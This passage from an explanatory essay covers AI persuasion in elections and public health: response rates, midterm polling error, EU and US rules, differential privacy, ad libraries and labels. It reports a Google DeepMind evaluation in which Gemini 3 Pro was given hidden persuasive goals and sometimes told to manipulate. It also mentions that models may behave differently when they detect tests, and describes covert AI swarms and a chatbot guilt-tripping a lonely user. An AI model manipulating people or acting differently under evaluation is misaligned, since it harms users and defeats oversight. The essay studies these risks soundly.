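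In 2020, Biden won Arizona by 10,457 votes out of about 3.4 million. Suppose a campaign had texted all those voters, 1.7% had replied, and one in ten of those who replied, about 5,800 people, had switched sides. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin would have changed by about 11,600 votes, enough to reverse the result.

Several things would have to go right for this to happen. A shift of 10 points on a scale of agreement with a policy doesn't mean that one person in ten changes their vote, and Kalla and Broockman's average estimated effect for general elections was zero. The other party would also have to do nothing. The campaign couldn't know in advance which state would be this close, so it would have to pay for texts in several. Still, a well-funded party could afford that, and 0.17 points might be worth the money.

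Another concern is that AI lowers the cost of persuasion, though less than one might expect. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods. A budget of $1 million would persuade roughly 13,000 to 21,000 people instead of 10,000. The saving is limited because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which remains high even if the conversation itself costs almost nothing.

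AI assistants avoid much of that cost, because people come to them with questions. Some campaigns are already trying to influence the answers. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes CampSight, a system built by the liberal-leaning group Run for Something to track chatbots' answers to voters about its candidates. One candidate for a transport board near Denver found that chatbots had no information about the election he was running in. He fixed this by getting himself and his opponents listed on Ballotpedia, a website about elections.

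That helped voters, but someone could use the same approach to plant a misleading account of an opponent. This requires no profiles of voters, because their own questions determine what they are shown. David Rand told Marketplace that conversations averaging about six minutes with a chatbot built to persuade had three to four times the effect of a standard political advert. The chatbots that voters normally use are not instructed to persuade, so altering the sources those chatbots read would probably have much less effect.

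Automated networks of fake accounts might get around the low response rate because they wouldn't need anyone to reply. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025), by Schroeder and colleagues, warns of large groups of AI agents that infiltrate online communities, coordinate in secret and continually test which messages work. Such a swarm could make an unpopular view look common, and people who only read the discussion might adjust their own views to fit in.

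The formula above leaves out this kind of influence and what people pass on to each other. In the Facebook experiment, the estimated effect through friends was more than four times the direct effect. If opinions spread as much as the reminder's effect did, 0.17 points would become almost 1 point. Most outcomes in the Honduran health trial did not detectably spread, so there is little reason to expect this, but the possibility means that the formula doesn't give an upper limit.

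There is little evidence yet that swarms work. Tadepalli mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China, and doubts that they changed anyone's mind. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured the accounts' effect.

### What the midterm results can show

Tadepalli also concludes from the midterms that AI messages did not change many minds. If they had, he argues, there should have been a late swing towards the party that sent them, and the polls would have partly missed it. Republicans paid for most of the AI adverts, so they should have done better than their polls. Instead the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

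Polls are not accurate enough to detect these effects. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, calculates that Democrats beat their final polling averages by 3.5 points on average, and that the typical miss since 1998 has been about 2.8 points in either direction. An effect of 0.17 points, or even 0.8, would be too small to distinguish from errors of that size.

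We can work out how much the result should change someone's mind. If polling misses follow a bell curve centred on zero, an average miss of 2.8 points means a standard deviation of about 3.5. Suppose someone thought beforehand that AI was equally likely to have done nothing or to have improved the Republicans' margin by a certain amount after the final polls. A miss of 3.5 points in the Democrats' favour should change that 50% chance of an effect as follows:

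| Supposed gain for Republicans | Chance of it before the result | Chance of it after the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 50% | 46% |
| 3 points | 50% | 23% |

The result is therefore moderate evidence against a large effect and almost no evidence against a small one.

The political scientist Costas Panagopoulos told Stevenson (2026), in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, that a gap between polls and results can come from late changes of mind or from mistakes in the polls. Morris thinks most of the 2026 gap came from wrong guesses about who would vote. In his September and October polls, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, and the projected result was a 14-point lead. If he is right, the polls measured opinion fairly well and there was little late swing towards either party.

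Kellner (2026), in *Where America's pollsters got the mid-terms wrong*, partly disagrees, attributing about half of the error to young voters, who moved towards the Democrats more than any other age group. That is a real change of opinion, but there is no particular reason to connect it with AI messages, and it may have happened well before the final polls.

Comparing the October polls with the result wouldn't reveal persuasion from earlier in the year. AI-generated adverts had been running in Texas since January. If one of them changed somebody's mind in March and the change lasted, the October polls would already have reflected it, and would have matched the result.

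Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that anger about AI data centres also helped the Democrats in key races. Talarico's campaign attacked his opponent over data centres and labelled one of its own adverts as made by humans. The Republicans' AI adverts may therefore have affected the election by putting some voters off.

The low reply rates support Tadepalli's conclusion better than the election result does. They come from the campaigns that used the conversational method that works best in experiments, and about 98 or 99 of every 100 people who received a text never had the conversation.

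## Rules and technical defences

Governments and companies can restrict the data a campaign collects, how it chooses its audience or the techniques it uses, and they can require it to operate openly. Most of these defences also affect honest campaigns, because a health authority promoting flu jabs uses many of the same methods as a propagandist.

### Restricting the data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires any organisation that uses personal data to have a legal ground for doing so, such as the person's consent, a public body's official duties or a "legitimate interest". Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, which include data about health, religion and political opinions. A separate directive requires websites to ask users before storing most cookies.

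These rules may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The part on AI took effect in July 2026, but the part on data is not yet law. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

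According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Commission wanted some data to stop counting as personal even if someone could use them to identify a person, but the member states rejected this. The change could have helped companies that trade in hashed email addresses and advertising identifiers, since a company that couldn't match a code to a name might have argued that the GDPR no longer applied to it.

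In other ways the member states' text is looser than current law. It would let companies use personal data to develop AI on the basis of legitimate interest, which many already do despite legal doubts. It would also drop the consent requirement for some cookies, including those that measure adverts chosen to suit a page rather than a person, as Rijo (2026) explains in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. The health authority could then count how many people saw its advert on a news site without asking their permission. If a visitor refused cookies that still need consent, the site would have to wait four months before asking again.

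The United States has long relied on state laws and individual FTC cases instead of a general privacy law. The FTC's orders against location-data brokers bind only the companies they name. Many state privacy laws exempt public bodies and non-profit organisations, so they do little to restrain political campaigns. California's Delete Act goes further by letting residents send a single deletion request to every registered data broker. Brokers had to start acting on these requests in August 2026, but the law helps only residents who know about it and use it.

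Limits on identifiers can have a large effect when people don't have to seek them out. After Apple made iPhone apps ask permission to track users, Meta estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. The harm to honest campaigns depends on what other data they have. A charity that finds its audience through data brokers could lose most of its targeting, while a health authority with its own vaccination records would lose much less.

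*Differential privacy* is a technical defence that lets an organisation learn about a group while hiding each member's data behind random noise. It guarantees that changing one person's data can alter the probability of any published result by no more than a fixed factor. The simplest version uses coins. Suppose the authority asks people whether the flu vaccine can cause flu. Each person secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. If 40% of people hold the belief, then

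0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 50% = 45%

will say "yes", and the authority can work backwards from 45% to 40%. But it can't tell what Maria believes. Someone who holds the belief says "yes" 75% of the time and someone who doesn't says it 25% of the time, so her answer can change the odds by a factor of at most three.

The guarantee is mathematical, but the noise makes the estimate less precise. With 5,000 respondents, the margin of error rises from about 1.4 points to 2.8, and the authority would need roughly four times as many people to bring it back to 1.4. Even with the noise, the authority can still discover that renters of Maria's age tend to hold the belief, and guess that she does too.

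### Restricting who sees the message

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) bans online platforms from using sensitive data to profile people for advertising. A health authority therefore can't pay a platform to find people with asthma, who are at greater risk from flu, although it may be able to use medical records to contact them directly. A platform's software could still find many of them through apparently harmless data, such as an interest in air purifiers, and a regulator might never notice.

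The EU has stricter rules for political adverts. Since October 2025, its regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising has allowed campaigns to target online adverts with personal data only if they collected the data directly from the person and got explicit consent for this purpose. The regulation also bans profiling with sensitive data altogether. This removes much of the known benefit of targeting, because a person's party preference counts as sensitive. In the experiment by Tappin and colleagues, targeting by a single characteristic such as party made adverts up to 70% more effective.

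Meta and Google responded by leaving the EU market for political adverts. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta blames "unworkable requirements and legal uncertainties". It stopped delivering such adverts on 6 October 2025. Dachwitz (2026), in *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD*, calls the withdrawal a calculated choice by companies that could have followed the rules. Who Targets Me, a group that monitors political adverts, puts more of the blame on the law in *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026). It thinks the platforms would probably have stayed if the EU had required only transparency and checks on advertisers.

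Who Targets Me also argues that the withdrawal helped Germany's far-right AfD in the Saxony-Anhalt state election of September 2026. Before the 2025 federal election, the AfD accounted for only 2.75% of spending on political adverts on the major platforms, and the Greens spent about ten times as much. Mainstream parties therefore lost more when the adverts stopped, while the AfD could still rely on posts that spread without payment. But the group has not measured how many votes this changed. When Allcott and colleagues removed political adverts from Americans' feeds in 2020, they detected no effect on opinions of the candidates or on turnout. If political adverts have little effect on voters, the withdrawal should have changed few votes.

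Political adverts still get past the platforms' own bans. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes a Facebook page that ran 121 adverts for five AI-generated political videos in the 50 days before Hungary's April election. Meta classified every advert as political and kept removing them, but the operators reposted the same content, in 96% of cases by the following day. Meta treated each advert as a new case and apparently never acted against the campaign as a whole. Researchers also reported 15 adverts to Google, most of them similar to ones Meta had taken down, and Google removed none. In Ireland, politicians' adverts were still running on Meta's platforms in September, according to The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026).

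These bans may hinder honest campaigns more than determined propagandists. The EU regulation exempts official public information that isn't meant to influence a vote. But Meta's ban also covers "social issues", which could include vaccination, and a health authority is unlikely to keep reposting a forbidden advert, as a propagandist might. The European Commission met advertisers, platforms and others on 4 November to discuss how to make the rules clearer and easier to follow, according to its *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026).

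### Is hidden influence always wrong?

Lawmakers need to define manipulation before they can forbid it. The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Online Manipulation* (2019) that manipulation is hidden influence. Persuading people means giving them reasons they can examine, and coercing them means openly taking away their options. A manipulator secretly exploits a weakness in how people make decisions, so that they think the decision is entirely their own. On this view, manipulation wrongs people even if it leads them to act in their own interest.

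Defenders of *nudging*, such as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, reply that people can't avoid influencing each other in ways they don't notice. The health authority has to design its letter somehow. If it gives Maria an appointment she can cancel, she is probably more likely to go than if she has to book one herself, and she may never think about why. Thaler and Sunstein consider this acceptable if she can easily refuse and officials would be willing to defend the method in public. A critic could answer that officials might be willing to defend a method without ever telling people about it.

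Targeted health calls are a harder case. Maria knows who is ringing and why vaccination matters, but not that a model picked her because she seemed undecided. The authority can say that it has staff for only 100,000 calls and that choosing people well produces far more vaccinations. That is a good reason to target people, but not to hide the targeting. The caller could tell her, "We're ringing people who we think might not get round to it." If the call works just as well after that, the authority never needed the secrecy, but if it stops working, Susser and colleagues' objection looks much stronger.

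Secrecy is only part of the problem. A chatbot that tells a lonely user how sad it will be if he logs off is hiding nothing, and he may recognise the tactic and still give in.

The dispute is also about whether the law should forbid manipulation only if it causes harm. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish *process harm*, damage to someone's ability to reason, from *outcome harm*, a bad result such as losing money. Suppose a company had its chatbot covertly argue against users' views on basic income, as Velez and colleagues did, but without telling users that they were in an experiment. Anyone who cares about process would object even if nobody changed their mind, while someone who cares only about outcomes would find little to object to, since the effect on opinion in that study was tiny.

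### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU chose a test that depends heavily on outcomes. Article 5 of its AI Act forbids some manipulative uses of AI, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists four conditions, all of which a case must meet:

1. Someone sells, deploys or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
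3. These techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by making them appreciably less able to make an informed decision. People then decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Under the Commission's guidelines, there must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same requirement of significant harm.

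These conditions would be difficult to prove. Suppose a company's chatbot covertly discourages flu jabs, and vaccination among its 1,000,000 users falls from 50% to 49%. About 10,000 people then miss a jab they would have had, but nobody can tell which 10,000. Even with a random control group, a regulator would need about 20,000 people in each group to reduce the margin of error to 1 point, the same size as the effect. It would also have to argue that the harm was significant, even though most people who miss a flu jab don't become seriously ill.

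The regulator would have some advantages. The ban covers groups as well as individuals and applies to likely as well as actual harm, and the guidelines take scale and cumulative effects into account. If the company had run its own randomised experiments, the results could be the best evidence against it. The regulator's case would be much weaker if the company had never measured its effect.

The ban is hard to apply to political persuasion because the guidelines describe harm as physical, psychological or financial, and changing someone's vote isn't obviously any of these. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that profiling for political targeting could have a significant effect on citizens without causing significant harm.

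Lawyers and researchers also disagree about whether the manipulation must be intentional. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reads the ban as covering only intentional manipulation, and objects that it misses output that is accurate but misleading. The Future of Privacy Forum reads it as covering unintended manipulation too, and *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), which relies on a draft of the Act, concludes that the harm need only be reasonably foreseeable. The broader reading better fits the final text, which includes the words "the objective, or the effect", but a company's lawyers could cite the word "purposefully" in the second condition to argue for the narrower one.

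The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The Digital Omnibus left the ban in place and added two bans on AI-generated sexual imagery, which took effect on 2 December 2026. Enforcement has been slow. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced its first completed inspections for any prohibited AI practice in September 2026, in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*.

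The ban should restrict honest campaigns very little. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes the guidelines' statement that personalised adverts are "not inherently manipulative". An emotional appeal is also allowed if it is open and accurate, so the authority could tell Maria a true story about someone who nearly died of flu.

### American rules on messages

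American law mostly regulates how a message is delivered and whether it deceives people. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, but it has little power over political speech, which the First Amendment strongly protects. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on phone calls, so a campaign generally needs consent before using one to call a mobile phone. The same rule would stop a health authority from having an AI call a million people without their consent.

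In 2021 the US Supreme Court made it easier to send automated text messages by narrowing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act's definition of an automatic dialling system to equipment that generates random or sequential numbers. Software that texts people on a voter list usually falls outside that definition, which helps explain how campaigns could send AI-assisted texts to so many voters in 2026.

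A California law in force since 2019 forbids using an online bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence a vote or a sale. Many states restrict deceptive AI-generated images and recordings of candidates, but federal courts struck down two such California laws in 2025. None of these rules would stop a chatbot labelled as an AI from arguing one side of an issue with carefully chosen facts.

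### What AI developers forbid and test

AI companies' policies can prohibit persuasion that the law allows. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy, for example, forbids using its models to target voters. Companies disagree about how serious the risk is. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities it tracks under its main safety framework, and said it would handle the problem through its usage rules. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework the same year.

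Akbulut and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro. In nine experiments, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered a question about public policy, finance or health. Some read one-sided information cards, while others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one answer. In some conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, and in others they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, in some cases with real money.

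The model could manipulate when told to, and it changed people's beliefs and behaviour. But how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much people changed. A company that only counts suspicious phrases in transcripts could therefore miss the most effective conversations. Results differed between countries and subjects, so a reassuring test in one country is weak evidence about another.

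The test has important gaps. Its measure of success includes people persuaded by good arguments. It also covers only single conversations, whereas a system running the full loop would choose the most persuadable people, test messages on them and keep contacting them for months. A model might also behave differently when tested. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

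Safeguards in the model can work, as GPT-5.2's refusals and the accuracy instruction did in the experiments by Costello and colleagues. They would cost the health authority almost nothing, but someone who runs a downloadable model can remove them.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's list of systemic risks includes harmful manipulation, according to McNeil (2026) in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*.

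### Ad libraries, audits and labels

The DSA requires the largest platforms to publish a searchable library of their adverts, including who paid and the main targeting criteria. Alliance4Europe could trace the Hungarian campaign only because Meta has such a library. But the library didn't show when Meta had classified an advert as political, or whether an advert had expired or Meta had removed it. Ad libraries also don't contain an advertiser's uplift scores, the results of its experiments, or people's private conversations with chatbots.

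The largest platforms must also pay for independent audits every year, but these have not yet shown much about whether the safeguards work. The European Commission's study *Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks* (2026) concludes that the Digital Services Act (DSA) has so far failed to clarify whether they do.

Outsiders can run some tests without a platform's help, as Piccardi and colleagues did with their browser extension. Auditing a chatbot is harder if it manipulates only a few people, because a random sample of conversations may include few or none of theirs. Sending the chatbot the same question from test accounts with different personalities would be more efficient, although the chatbot might detect that the accounts are tests.

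Labels are the easiest defence to adopt. Under the AI Act, developers must make chatbots disclose that they are AI and must mark AI-generated content. The Digital Omnibus gave developers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, but it did not otherwise delay these duties, as Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes.

There is little evidence that labels protect people. In the earlier experiment that warned people about the targeting, adverts matched to personality kept their advantage. Meguellati and colleagues found that AI-made adverts lost 21.2 percentage points of support among people who recognised them as AI-made, but still did better than human-made ones overall. Those people had guessed the source themselves and may have disliked AI adverts more than others would, so a label might have a smaller effect.

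Meguellati and colleagues also cite research by Tang and others, which found that people often failed to notice unlabelled personalised adverts in chatbots' answers, and trusted the chatbot less when the adverts were labelled. That loss of trust may be deserved, but it could also weaken honest messages, while a propagandist with fake accounts would leave the label off. If a label reduced the effect of the authority's calls to group B from 6 points to 5, the campaign would lose 1,000 of its 6,000 extra vaccinations.
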